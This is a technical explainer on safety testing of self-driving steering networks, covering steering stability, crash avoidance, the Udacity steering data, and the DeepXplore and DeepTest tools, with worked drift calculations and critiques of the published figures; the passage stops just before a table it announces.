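# Safety properties of self-driving perception: stable steering and crash avoidance when light, shadow or visibility changes

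## How a driving network steers, and what it means to stay safe when the scene changes

A self-driving car relies on sensors, mainly cameras, to find the road and whatever is on it. The camera image of a single stretch of road can vary greatly. Low sun washes it out, trees cast shadows across it, rain blurs it, and at night most of it is black. The lane and the path a careful driver would take stay the same. A scene change is a change of this kind, which alters how the road looks but not its layout.

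Engineers state two main safety demands about scene changes. Steering stability limits how far the steering output, a number that a program computes from an image, may move when the scene changes. Crash avoidance requires that the whole car, driving itself, hit nothing and stay on the road under stated conditions. Much of the research since 2017 concerns what engineers can infer about crash avoidance from steering stability.

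### Two ways to turn an image into steering

A modular driving system divides the work among four parts. One finds lanes, vehicles and people in the sensor data, another predicts how they will move, a third plans a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The first part usually contains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which are adjusted using examples. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the network labels every pixel of the image and ordinary software does the rest.

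An end-to-end driving network turns a camera image directly into a steering command or a planned path. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 is the simplest example. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained this nine-layer network, which has about 250,000 weights, to turn the image from one forward-facing camera into a single steering value. According to NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, each steering decision depends only on the current frame.

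For training data, the team recorded about 72 hours of human driving. Cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while the car's internal data network logged the driver's steering. The team stored each steering command as 1/r, one divided by the turning radius in metres, which is zero on a straight road, negative to the left and positive to the right. Training then adjusted the weights to shrink the mean squared error (MSE):

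MSE = (1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is an image, f(xᵢ) is the network's output for it, yᵢ is the recorded steering command, and n is the number of images. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 0.4 counts as much as sixteen errors of 0.1.

A network trained only on well-centred images gets no examples of how to return to the lane. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images from cameras to the left and right, along with artificially shifted and rotated views, and labelled each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. They also recorded in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, by day and night, sometimes with glare from a low sun. However, the training did not require the same output for the same road in two different lights. MSE is calculated for each image separately, so any steering stability DAVE-2 had was a by-product of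 varied data. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, lists among the team's early questions whether video paired with steering commands contains enough information for the task.

Bojarski and colleagues first tested the network in a simulator that warped recorded video to show what the camera would have filmed had the network been steering. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. On the road, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns. In simulation, each intervention counts as six seconds without self-steering. By that rule, the remaining 2% on the road would come to twelve takeovers an hour. The road figure also combines all conditions, so a weakness that appears only in low sun could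 go unnoticed.

A system's design affects where an error shows. If a modular system mistakes a shadow for a lane marking, an engineer can find the false marking in the perception part's output, before any steering happens. DAVE-2 has no separate perception output to inspect, and Bojarski and colleagues concede that one cannot cleanly separate the layers that extract features from those that act as a controller. But Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that errors in modular systems accumulate as they pass from one part to the next.

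Driving systems of 2025 and 2026 are rather different from DAVE-2. Xu and colleagues describe designs that keep recognisable parts for perception, prediction and planning but train them together towards a shared goal. Newer designs, such as LMDrive and OpenDriveVLA, join a language model to the driving network so that it can take instructions in words. Driving systems now usually output a planned path. In 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo set researchers the task of producing waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next several seconds, using images from eight cameras that cover the full circle around the car. Many systems add LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. All sixteen driving datasets that Xu and colleagues tabulate have camera images, and twelve also have LiDAR. Extra sensors help when one camera fails, but engineers then have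 more inputs to test.

### The Udacity recordings

Much of the early testing research used one public collection of driving data from Udacity, an online-education company. In 2016 Udacity began an open-source self-driving car project and ran contests around it, including one to predict steering from images. Heyse and Bouton (2016), in *End-to-end Driving Controls Predictions from Images*, describe recordings from a Lincoln MKZ with three front cameras running at 20 frames per second. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, count 101,396 training images and 5,614 test images, each paired with the human driver's steering at that moment.

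Other papers give 33,808 training images. The two figures are consistent if one counts all the cameras and the other counts only the centre camera. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (Valiente, Zaman and colleagues, 2019) puts the total at about 100,000 images, of which some 33,000 come from the centre camera. The training drives include some variety of light. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) lists one drive of 221 seconds in direct sunlight with many lighting changes. The test images amount to less than five minutes of driving, and Ul Haq and colleagues found only sunny scenes in them. Testing a network on fog, rain or darkness with these images therefore requires adding those conditions artificially.

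Everything that follows depends on the unit of the steering labels, which is less certain than most papers suggest. The testing literature treats the labels as scaled, with 1 meaning 25 degrees at the front wheels. That reading comes from Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), whose testing tool is DeepTest. Ul Haq and colleagues adopted it, noting in a footnote that they could find no other statement of the unit. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) keeps it. Valiente and colleagues instead plot the same labels in radians and call them steering-wheel angles. Their plot covers only the angles between −1 and 1, which implies that some labels fall outside that range. None would if the labels were scaled to a maximum of 1.

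The car's software also suggests that the labels are in radians. The *SteeringReport* message in ROS's *dbw_ford_msgs*, a set of control messages for the Lincoln MKZ, gives the steering-wheel angle in radians. If so, a label of 1 means about 57 degrees at the steering wheel. Assuming a steering ratio of 15 to 1, that turns the tyres by about 3.8 degrees, less than a sixth of 25. Research papers that convert Udacity scores into degrees mostly use the 25-degree reading, so their degrees are best treated as nominal.

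*Deep Steering* (2017) provides a baseline for judging steering scores by testing a program that always outputs zero, meaning straight ahead. Its root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of MSE) on the test images is 0.2077, compared with 0.1604 for a rebuilt DAVE-2 and 0.0637 for the best network in that comparison. Because most driving is nearly straight, the program's score makes it look better than it would perform on the road. Pei and colleagues report accuracy as one minus MSE, and on that scale the always-straight program would score almost 96%.

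Tian and colleagues probably mislabeled the error of Chauffeur, which took third place in the Udacity contest. They give it as an MSE of 0.06, which would make Chauffeur worse than the always-straight program, whose MSE is 0.043. Ul Haq and colleagues list Chauffeur's published score, 0.058, as an RMSE, which is almost certainly correct.

### The missing answer key

A test needs a rule for deciding whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. Arithmetic is the oracle for a program that adds numbers, but nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every image. Tian and colleagues observe that there is usually no single correct angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations, and that a full specification would mean recreating the logic of a human driver.

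The driver's recorded steering is only a partial guide to correct steering, because it is one acceptable answer among several and, as Ul Haq and colleagues note, it wavers even on straight road. Bojarski and colleagues did not rely on the driver's position either, and marked the lane centre by hand for each frame used in their simulator.

Researchers can test a steering network without knowing the right angle for each altered image by comparing outputs. In differential testing, they give several networks the same image and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Pei and colleagues introduced this for steering networks, using darkened and partly blocked images. Another method uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for an original and an altered image should relate. Tian and colleagues used one to limit how much the steering angle may change in rain, fog or different light.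 With either method, a computer can generate and check thousands of cases unattended.

### The properties in symbols

Let x be a camera image, f(x) the steering output, and T a scene change, so that T(x) is the altered image. Differential testing checks an agreement property. For any two networks fᵢ and fⱼ under test, and every allowed T:

|fᵢ(T(x)) − fⱼ(T(x))| ≤ ε

The number ε (epsilon) is the largest difference the tester will accept. A looser version requires only that the networks steer in the same direction. Agreement is weak evidence of safety, because networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. When they disagree, at least one is probably wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

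Steering stability needs only one network. For every image x in a stated set and every allowed scene change T:

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε

The words "every" and "allowed" make this property difficult. A test tries only some scene changes, so one failure refutes the property, but no number of passes establishes it for untested changes. The allowed set must also exclude changes that remove the information a driver needs. It should include light fog but not fog that hides the road entirely, because the right response then is to slow down or stop, and an unchanged steering angle would not show that the car is safe.

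Stability also says nothing about whether the original output was any good. The always-straight program has perfect steering stability, with ε equal to zero, and would leave the road at the first bend. The property becomes useful when it joins a separate check on accuracy. If y is an acceptable angle for the scene, then

|f(T(x)) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + ε

The error on the altered image is at most the error on the original plus the stability limit. So a network that is accurate on a sunlit image and stable when that image is darkened is also accurate on the darkened version, with an error no larger than that sum.

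Crash avoidance takes more symbols because it concerns a whole drive. Let sₜ be the state of the car and its surroundings at step t, including position, heading and speed, and let xₜ be the image that the camera records in that state under lighting and weather c. The network outputs f(xₜ), the car responds, and the next state follows:

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, f(xₜ))

The function g represents the car's physics and the behaviour of everyone else on the road. Crash avoidance holds if, for every starting state and every condition c in the stated set, the car does not collide or leave the road in any state sₜ during the drive. Researchers often measure a distance instead. For example, Ul Haq and colleagues count a safety violation when the car is 1.5 metres or more from the lane centre.

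Two kinds of test differ in whether they include the loop in that equation. In a recorded-image test, the network receives stored images, and its output has no effect on the next one. If it steers slightly left, the next image still comes from where the human driver went. In a closed-loop test, the network's commands move the car, in a simulator or on a road, and so change what the camera records next. Stability and agreement are easy to check because they need only recorded images, but crash avoidance has to be tested in a closed loop.

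A network can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Ul Haq and colleagues show a simulated drive in which the error on each image stayed below one degree, but the small errors added up and the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Conversely, a large error on one frame may do no harm if the next frames correct it.

### A dirty lens and a hidden pedestrian

"Blocked view" can refer to two problems. Lens blockage occurs when dirt, water or an object covers part of the camera's view. A hidden road user is a person or vehicle that the camera cannot record because something in the scene, such as a parked van, is in the way.

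The formula for steering stability fits lens blockage well, because the road has not changed and most of the image is intact. Pei and colleagues simulated blockage by altering one small rectangle of the image, as if someone had covered part of the camera, and by scattering tiny black rectangles to imitate dirt. A second camera may capture what the blocked one misses, and a system can in principle detect that its lens is dirty.

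The formula cannot account for a hidden road user. If two streets look identical but a child is behind the parked van in one of them, the camera records the same image in both, so f(x) is also the same. A network could steer with perfect stability, match an attentive driver's steering angle exactly, and still hit the child. Safety here depends on passing the van slowly enough to stop, and only a statement about the whole drive can express that.

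The two problems can overlap. For example, a patch of mud may cover a pedestrian who would otherwise be visible. The car should then slow down, but steering stability requires only that the steering angle stay the same.

### From degrees to metres

A limit on steering change is given in degrees, but the danger depends on how many metres the car strays from its path. Converting degrees to metres requires knowing which angle the limit refers to. The road-wheel angle is the angle of the front tyres to the body of the car. The steering-wheel angle is how far the driver turns the wheel in the cabin, and it is many times larger. According to Autoware, an open-source driving software project, programs typically calculate the tyre angle from the steering-wheel angle using a gear ratio, which may not be constant.

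Suppose a car should be going straight and its front tyres sit at an angle δ instead. With a wheelbase L, the distance between the axles, the car follows a circle of radius L / tan(δ). Moving at speed v around a circle of radius r means a sideways acceleration of v²/r, which gives

a = v² · tan(δ) / L

Over a short time t, a car with sideways acceleration a drifts sideways by about ½ · a · t². With an error of 2 degrees at the road wheels and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) has a sideways acceleration of 1.3 m/s² and drifts about 0.65 metres in one second. Doubling the speed to 20 metres per second (72 km/h) quadruples both, to 5.2 m/s² and 2.6 metres.

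A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. At the lower speed it is still inside the lane after one second, but at the higher speed it crosses the line after a little over half a second. The formula somewhat overstates the drift because it leaves out tyre slip and the time the wheels take to turn. On a wet road, the tyres might not have enough grip to reach 5.2 m/s².

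The calculation also assumes that the error lasts the full second, or twenty frames in a row at Udacity's frame rate. At 20 metres per second, an error on one frame moves the car sideways by less than a centimetre during that frame, but it leaves the car pointing about 0.7 degrees off course. The car then drifts towards the edge of the lane at roughly a quarter of a metre per second until something corrects it. A lasting error, such as a long shadow might cause, is much more dangerous than a single-frame error of the same size.

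Confusing the steering-wheel angle with the angle at the tyres changes the result as much as speed does. At the assumed ratio of 15 to 1, two degrees at the steering wheel is 0.13 degrees at the tyres, which reduces the drift at 20 metres per second from 2.6 metres to about 17 centimetres. The doubt about Udacity's unit has a similar effect. An error of 0.1 on the label scale is 2.5 degrees at the tyres if Tian and colleagues are right, and about 0.4 degrees if the labels are steering-wheel radians. After one second at 20 metres per second, the car would drift 3.2 metres in the first case and half a metre in the second.

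To keep drift within 0.65 metres over one second, the road-wheel error must stay below 2 degrees at 10 metres per second, half a degree at 20, and 0.22 degrees at 30. A fixed angle limit ε therefore allows more drift at higher speeds, and a value strict enough for a residential street is far too loose for a motorway. DAVE-2's use of 1/r removes the wheelbase from the formula, but drift still depends on v². For planned paths, a limit in metres on how far a waypoint may shift already takes speed into account, because a waypoint is a position at a set time.

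Nobody can make the correction afterwards for the Udacity test images, because the inventory in *Deep Steering* lists steering angles and centre-camera frames for that recording but no speed.

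## DeepXplore: three steering networks shown darker and partly blocked images

Differential testing comes from software engineering. If two C compilers turn the same source code into programs that behave differently, at least one compiler probably has a bug. In 2017, Pei and colleagues applied the method to neural networks with DeepXplore, a tool that checks whether similar networks agree, for example on whether to steer left or right.

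DeepXplore also creates the images it uses to compare the networks. It starts from a recorded image and alters it in small steps, each calculated to make the networks' outputs differ more. The calculation requires access to each network's weights and to the values of its neurons, the small computing units that make up its layers.

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets that ranged from handwritten digits to malware. The three steering networks are variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2. DAVE-orig copies the published design. DAVE-norminit leaves out one normalisation layer and starts training from rescaled random weights. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers, with 844 neurons instead of 1,560, and its training randomly switches off neurons to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them.

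### How the search works

DeepXplore repeats the following steps:

1. Take a seed, an unaltered image on which all the networks agree.
2. Pick one network at random to become the odd one out.
3. In each network, pick a neuron that no saved test image has activated.
4. Calculate the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much a small change would separate the odd network's output from the others and raise the values of the chosen neurons.
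5. Adjust the gradient so that the change imitates different light, a blocked lens or a dirty one, and keeps every pixel between 0 and 255.
6. Change the image by one step along the adjusted gradient.
7. If the odd network now disagrees with the rest, save the image and move to the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 3.

DeepXplore keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, using gradients similar to those that training uses to adjust the weights. It stops when the saved images have activated a chosen share of the neurons.

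The quantity that each step tries to increase is the joint objective:

obj(x) = Σ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here c is the class that every network assigned to the seed, such as "car", and Fᵢ(x)[c] is the probability that network i assigns to that class for the altered image x. The sum covers every network except j, the one meant to disagree, and is large when the other networks still assign c a high probability. The second term makes the objective higher when network j assigns c a lower probability, and λ₁ sets the weight of that term. In the last term, fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that has not yet been active, and λ₂ sets the weight of activating it. For the driving networks, Pei and colleagues used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1.

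Gao (2018), in *Summary on DeepXplore*, gives an example in which three networks assign "car" probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the search picks the third, and λ₁ is 2. The first two terms add up to 0.7 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.3. If the search lowers the third network's probability to 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged, the total rises to 0.7 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9.

### When do two steering angles disagree?

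A steering network outputs a single steering value instead of class probabilities. The objective still works if this value replaces the probability. The search then pushes the odd network's value down and the other two up, towards opposite sides of the road. Unlike the classification objective, which holds the other networks to their original answer, this version pushes them away from it too, so none of the networks need be close to the original angle when they disagree.

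The stopping rule in step 7 is harder to apply to steering angles, because Pei and colleagues define disagreement as a difference in class. They don't state how many degrees apart two angles must be to count as different, so that rule is left to the driving script in their released code. Their examples contrast steering left with steering right. A rule based only on direction would count 0.1 degrees left and 0.1 degrees right on a straight road as a disagreement, though both are fine. Adding a minimum gap would exclude that case, but the number of disagreements would then depend on the gap chosen.

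Later work made this choice explicit. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), which attacks networks from the Udacity contest, sorts steering angles into left, straight and right using a threshold that a domain expert recommended. In *Arguing Machines* (2017), a second system checks the first one's steering decisions, and a human supervisor gets the case when the two differ by more than a fixed threshold. Lowering that threshold catches more errors but gives the supervisor more work. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that even someone who knew the best angle for a scene would struggle to decide in advance how large a deviation counts as an error.

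### Three ways to alter the image

To change the lighting, DeepXplore brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. It brightens the image if the average of the gradient is positive and darkens it otherwise. Pei and colleagues used a step size of 10 for the driving images, which moves every pixel by about 4% of its full range each round.

This leaves the search little freedom, because one number describes the whole alteration, however many pixels the image has, and the objective affects only whether each step brightens or darkens the image. An ordinary image has at most 510 possible whole-number shifts, 255 in each direction, so a program could try them all.

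To imitate a blocked lens, DeepXplore applies the gradient only inside one small rectangle of the image. The rectangle fills with whatever pattern best makes the networks disagree, so it is closer to a sticker designed with full knowledge of their weights than to a piece of plain tape.

To simulate dirt, DeepXplore picks a tiny patch at random in each round and only allows its pixels to get darker. If the average gradient in the patch would brighten it, DeepXplore leaves the patch unchanged. Small dark specks build up on the image over many rounds.

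### Neuron coverage

The last term of the objective comes from a second idea in the paper. Programmers measure how thorough a set of tests is by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This is useless for a neural network, because every image runs the same lines. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead:

NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

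T is the set of test images, N is the set of all neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for image x, and t is the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. If five of eight neurons each exceed t on at least one image, coverage is 62.5%. The formula printed in the paper counts a neuron only if every image in T activates it. Gao notes that this must be a mistake, since the pseudocode counts a neuron as soon as one image activates it.

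The evidence for neuron coverage is uneven. With ten random images, Pei and colleagues reached 100% code coverage on every network they tested, but only 2.5% to 3.9% neuron coverage on the three steering networks at a threshold of 0.75. This shows that code coverage is uninformative, but it shows little about neuron coverage. A better experiment used a 268-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two different digits, so which neurons are active is related to what an image contains.

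Pei and colleagues also ran the search on digits with and without the coverage term. In three runs, the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The altered images were also 7% to 30% further from their seeds in total pixel difference, which Pei and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. However, distance from the seed is a poor measure of variety, because a hundred images could all lie far from their seeds and still expose the same fault.

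DeepXplore reached full neuron coverage on the steering networks in 10 to 12 seconds from twelve seeds. This excludes the last, fully connected layers, whose neurons were hard to activate. Gao observes that the paper doesn't give the threshold for this result. If twelve seeds are enough for full coverage, coverage is a weak guide to when testing is finished.

Foretellix, which makes testing software for self-driving cars, raised a more basic objection in its blog post *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017). Tests can activate every neuron in a network without revealing that its developers forgot to train it on left-hand traffic. Pei and colleagues replied in the post that they completely agreed, and that full coverage doesn't guarantee finding every possible bug. *Technical Perspective*, an essay published alongside the 2019 version of their paper, predicts that researchers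 will replace this measure of coverage but keep the approach of searching for inputs that increase coverage. Tests on rain and fog images soon provided evidence specific to driving.

### What the search found on driving images

Before the search, the three steering networks had accuracies (one minus MSE) of 99.91%, 99.94% and 99.96%. These are surprisingly high, even though the always-straight program scores almost 96% on the same measure. They imply an RMSE between 0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.16 for the rebuilt DAVE-2 in *Deep Steering*.

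How the data was split probably explains much of the gap. The first version of the paper, which already contains these scores, describes a random split of 45,567 driving images into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a random split puts near-copies of most test images in the training set, and a network can score well without being able to handle an unfamiliar road.

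For each run of the search, Pei and colleagues drew 2,000 seeds at random from the test images. They report these numbers of altered images that made the networks disagree:

| Network | Accuracy (1 − MSE) | Disagreements from 2,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | 99.91% | 1,720 |
| DAVE-norminit | 99.94% | 1,866 |
| DAVE-dropout | 99.96% | 1,930 |

If each seed produced at most one such image, the search succeeded on 86% to 96.5% of the seeds. It found the first disagreement in about half a second on a laptop.

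All these counts come from the light change alone. Pei and colleagues used the rectangle and the specks only for example pictures, so the counts don't measure the effect of lens blockage. They also don't measure how far the brightness had to move. An image that needed a barely visible shift counts the same as one that had to go nearly black, where disagreement would be no surprise. Pei and colleagues also warn that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of test quality for images, because tiny changes to one picture can produce many examples with a single cause.

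*Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepXplore with two other tools on digits, photographs and the Udacity images. One of them, the paper's own DAEGEN, needs no access to the networks' weights. It changes one random pixel at a time and keeps the changes that separate two networks' outputs while leaving the picture close to the original. Under the same settings, DAEGEN was the only one of the three tools that found a disagreement in every case. It is therefore easy to make these networks disagree even without DeepXplore's gradients, although single-pixel noise resembles a change of light even less than a uniform shift does.

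### The guardrail image

DeepXplore's best-known result is a pair of pictures of a bend with a guardrail. A DAVE-2 network steers left along the road when shown the original, but right, towards the rail, when shown a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues write in the caption that the car "crashes into the guardrail", and they list such crashes among the tool's findings in their abstract.

The test used recorded images, so no car crashed, even in simulation. The crash is inferred from the direction of one steering output. A real car would reach the rail only if the error lasted for many frames. It might well last that long, since dusk lasts much longer than one frame, but nobody tested the network on the images that would have followed. When Foretellix pointed out that a real car would also have other software around the network, Pei and colleagues agreed that it would have some kind of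 wrapper to handle the network's decisions, and added that the wrapper should be tested too.

The guardrail pair compares a network with itself, before and after a change in brightness, so it is a failure of steering stability. This is true of DeepXplore's disagreements more generally, because the search starts from images on which the networks agree. Suppose two networks differ by at most ε₀ on the seed x and by more than ε on the altered image T(x). The gap can only have grown because their outputs moved:

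|fᵢ(T(x)) − fᵢ(x)| + |fⱼ(T(x)) − fⱼ(x)| > ε − ε₀

If two networks' steering outputs start within ε₀ of each other and end more than ε apart, at least one output has moved by more than half of ε − ε₀. For example, if they start within 0.02 of each other and end more than 0.22 apart, at least one has moved by more than 0.1. If the networks should tolerate the scene change, this disagreement proves that at least one of them is unstable.

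DeepXplore misses errors that all three networks share. If darkness makes them all steer too far right by the same amount, their outputs still match, so DeepXplore does not flag the error.

### Errors that all the networks share

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect a mistake that every network makes. They argue that this matters little in practice because developers mostly build and train their networks independently, so a shared mistake is unlikely. Their own steering networks are a poor example of independence, since all three descend from one design and one team trained them on the same recordings. *Paper Summary* (2017), a blog post on DeepXplore, compares the method to N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. N-version programming also depends on most versions being free of the bug.

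Measurements on image classifiers contradict the assumption of low odds. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) finds the failures of separately trained networks too strongly correlated to treat as independent. Training two networks specifically to fail on different images improved their joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, with the correlation at around 0.5. That is still a lot. If each of two networks fails on a share p of images and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail together on a share

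p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If two networks each failed on 5% of images and their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of images. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, both would fail on 2.6% of images, about ten times as many, and more than half of the images that one network failed on would also make the other fail.

Complete driving systems also share weaknesses. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested eight of them, four modular and four end-to-end, and all eight had safety failures when changing from cautious driving to moving ahead, in at least two types of traffic scenario. Systems that share a type of failure may still fail on different inputs, so comparing them might catch some of these cases. But the result suggests that developing systems separately protects less than Pei and colleagues assumed.

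DeepXplore's developers told Foretellix that shared errors are a real limitation of differential testing. They said that some errors carry over from one network to another but many do not, and that DeepXplore is meant to find those that do not. Foretellix prefers separate checks written by people, such as a rule that the car must not hit other cars. Such a rule tests crash avoidance directly and needs no second network, but someone has to write it and test the whole car against it.

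Networks can also agree just because they are similar, so two identical copies of a dangerous network would pass every test. Pei and colleagues trained pairs of digit-reading networks that were alike except for a few training images. When the training sets differed by 100 images out of 60,000, the search needed 616 rounds on average to find a disagreement. When they differed by a single image, it stopped after 1,000 rounds without finding one.

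### Which network is wrong?

With three networks, DeepXplore always ends with two against one. Pei and colleagues used the majority's answer to label new training images automatically. They added 100 such images to the training data of three digit-reading networks, which raised accuracy by 1% to 3% more than adding random or adversarial images did. They did not try this with steering, where the majority is less trustworthy because the search picks at random which network will disagree before it starts, and then tries to produce that split.

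Sometimes two networks disagree and neither is wrong. Foretellix gives the example of a car that could turn either left or right, and notes that a person might have to go through a long list of disagreements to find the real errors. Matos Júnior and colleagues argue instead that a disagreement reveals a problem whichever network is at fault. That is mostly fair when both networks agreed on the original image and the change to it was small, since at least one network has changed its output without a good reason.

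Researchers now also make this kind of comparison between the simulators they use to test driving networks. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes MultiSim, a tool that runs the same test in several simulators. In one case, the car leaves the road segment in BeamNG but stays in its lane in Donkey. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be a fault of that simulator.

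### A uniform shift is not dusk

DeepXplore darkens an image by subtracting the same amount from every pixel. Unlike fading daylight, this leaves lane markings as distinct from the asphalt as before until pixels reach zero. For example, if a lane marking has a pixel value of 200 and the asphalt beside it 80, subtracting 60 gives 140 and 20, and the difference is still 120. If half the light disappears instead and the pixel values fall in proportion, they become 100 and 40, and the difference shrinks to 60. In real low light, the camera also lengthens its exposure, which adds blur and noise, and headlights brighten only part of the road.

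The test can miss real failures, since a network that copes with a uniform change in brightness might still fail to detect road markings at dusk. It can also report failures that don't matter in practice, because the network might be reacting to an image that no camera would record.

Shadows differ even more from a uniform shift, which creates no new edges. A tree's shadow darkens one part of the road and ends in a sharp edge, which a network may treat as a lane line. Pei and colleagues told Foretellix that they had chosen their image changes because gradients can guide them efficiently, and conceded that the set was inflexible. In the 2019 version of the paper, they add that gradients are hard to calculate for snow and rain, and that simulating shadows from other objects was still an open problem.

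## DeepTest and DeepRoad: a limit on how far steering may move in rain, fog or changed light

DeepXplore needs several networks to compare and gradients to guide its search, so it can't test a single network or add rain. Tian and colleagues, including two of DeepXplore's developers, built DeepTest to do both. It edits recorded images with ordinary image software and checks each network's output against a metamorphic relation. They tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity contest.

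### The relation

The simplest relation would require the same steering angle before and after the change. Tian and colleagues rejected it because flagging every small difference would cause many false alarms. A very generous limit would miss real errors. Their compromise allows each network an error in proportion to the errors it already makes on unaltered images:

(f(T(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

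Here yᵢ is the human driver's recorded steering for image i, MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ (lambda) is a multiplier the tester chooses. Because the error is squared, quadrupling λ only doubles the allowed angle.

The relation compares the network's output on the changed image with the driver's angle, not with the network's output on the original image, so it doesn't quite measure steering stability. A network that steers equally badly on a clear image and in fog breaks the relation even though its output hasn't changed, while a network whose output swings from one side of the driver's angle to the other can satisfy it. Still, most violations seem to come from the image changes, since the mean squared error was 0.41 on the violating images and 0.035 on their originals.

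The limit is also looser for a less accurate network. Tian and colleagues measured an error of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch, so at the same λ, Epoch's steering angle can differ from the driver's by at least 1.4 times as much before DeepTest flags it. The number of violations is therefore a poor way to rank the networks.

### From λ to degrees

The main results use λ = 5. Chauffeur's stated MSE is 0.06, so the relation allows a squared error of 0.3, or an error of about 0.55 on the label scale. If a label of 1 means 25 degrees at the front wheels, the limit is 13.7 degrees, more than half of the car's steering range to one side. If 0.06 is instead a root mean squared error (RMSE), the MSE is 0.0036 and the limit is 3.4 degrees.

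The 0.06 is almost certainly an RMSE, the measure the contest used to rank its entries. The project's released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, suggests how the mix-up happened. For all three networks, the scripts calculate an RMSE and print it under the name "mse". It is unclear which number was used for the violation counts. If the program put the printed 0.06 into the relation unchanged, the limit really was 13.7 degrees.

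The same code copies the steering-wheel angle from the car's messages into the label file without rescaling it. This suggests that a label of 1 means one radian at the steering wheel, or about 3.8 degrees at the tyres. The two uncertainties together give four possible limits. The last column of the table shows the drift, calculated with the earlier formula, from an error that lasts one second at 36 km/h.

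| Chauffeur's 0.06 taken as | A label of 1 means | Allowed error at the tyres | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 25° at the front wheels | 13.7° | 4.5 m |
| RMSE | 25° at the front wheels | 3.4° | 1.1 m |
| MSE | 1 radian at the steering wheel | 2.1° | 0.7 m |
| RMSE | 1 radian at the steering wheel | 0.5° | 0.2 m |

A car with 0.8 metres to spare on each side would leave its lane under either of the 25-degree readings, and DeepTest would still pass the network. At twice the speed, only the strictest limit would keep the car in its lane. The recording behind the tests includes the car's speed, so DeepTest could have used a stricter limit at higher speeds.

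### The altered images

Tian and colleagues made 70,000 test images by altering each of 1,000 images in seven ways, with ten settings for each way. They changed brightness by adding between 10 and 100 to every pixel value, changed contrast by multiplying pixel values by 1.2 to 3, and applied several kinds of blur. They also shifted, rotated, sheared and enlarged the images. They used Photoshop filters to add fog and rain.

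The brightness settings only brighten images, which imitates overexposure, as in glare, but not dusk or night. These tests therefore mostly complement DeepXplore's darkened images.

The paper says the 1,000 images were picked at random, but ARiSE-Lab's script for Chauffeur uses consecutive frames. This makes sense because Chauffeur uses the previous 100 images to choose its next steering angle. However, 1,000 consecutive frames cover only about 50 seconds of driving, so a large number of violations may come from very few places on the road.

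### How the count depends on the settings

DeepTest has a second threshold, ε, meant to remove changes that alter the correct answer. For each change at each setting, such as a rotation of 12 degrees, it calculates the network's error over all the images and keeps the setting only if

|MSE_changed − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

This filter makes sense for a large rotation, where the driver's original angle may no longer be right, but it can hide the worst failures when the light changes. If adding 100 to every pixel makes a network steer badly on nearly every image, the average error jumps and the filter drops that setting. The count then leaves out all those failures and includes only failures at settings the network mostly handles.

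Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog or rain, reasoning that the steering should stay the same. Epoch's error rose by 0.08, from 0.10 on clear images to 0.18 in fog, so the filter at its main setting of 0.03 would have removed all of Epoch's fog failures.

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 violations across the three networks. The next table shows how the counts change with λ, with ε fixed at 0.03. "Simple" covers the seven basic changes, and "guided" covers images from a search that combines them.

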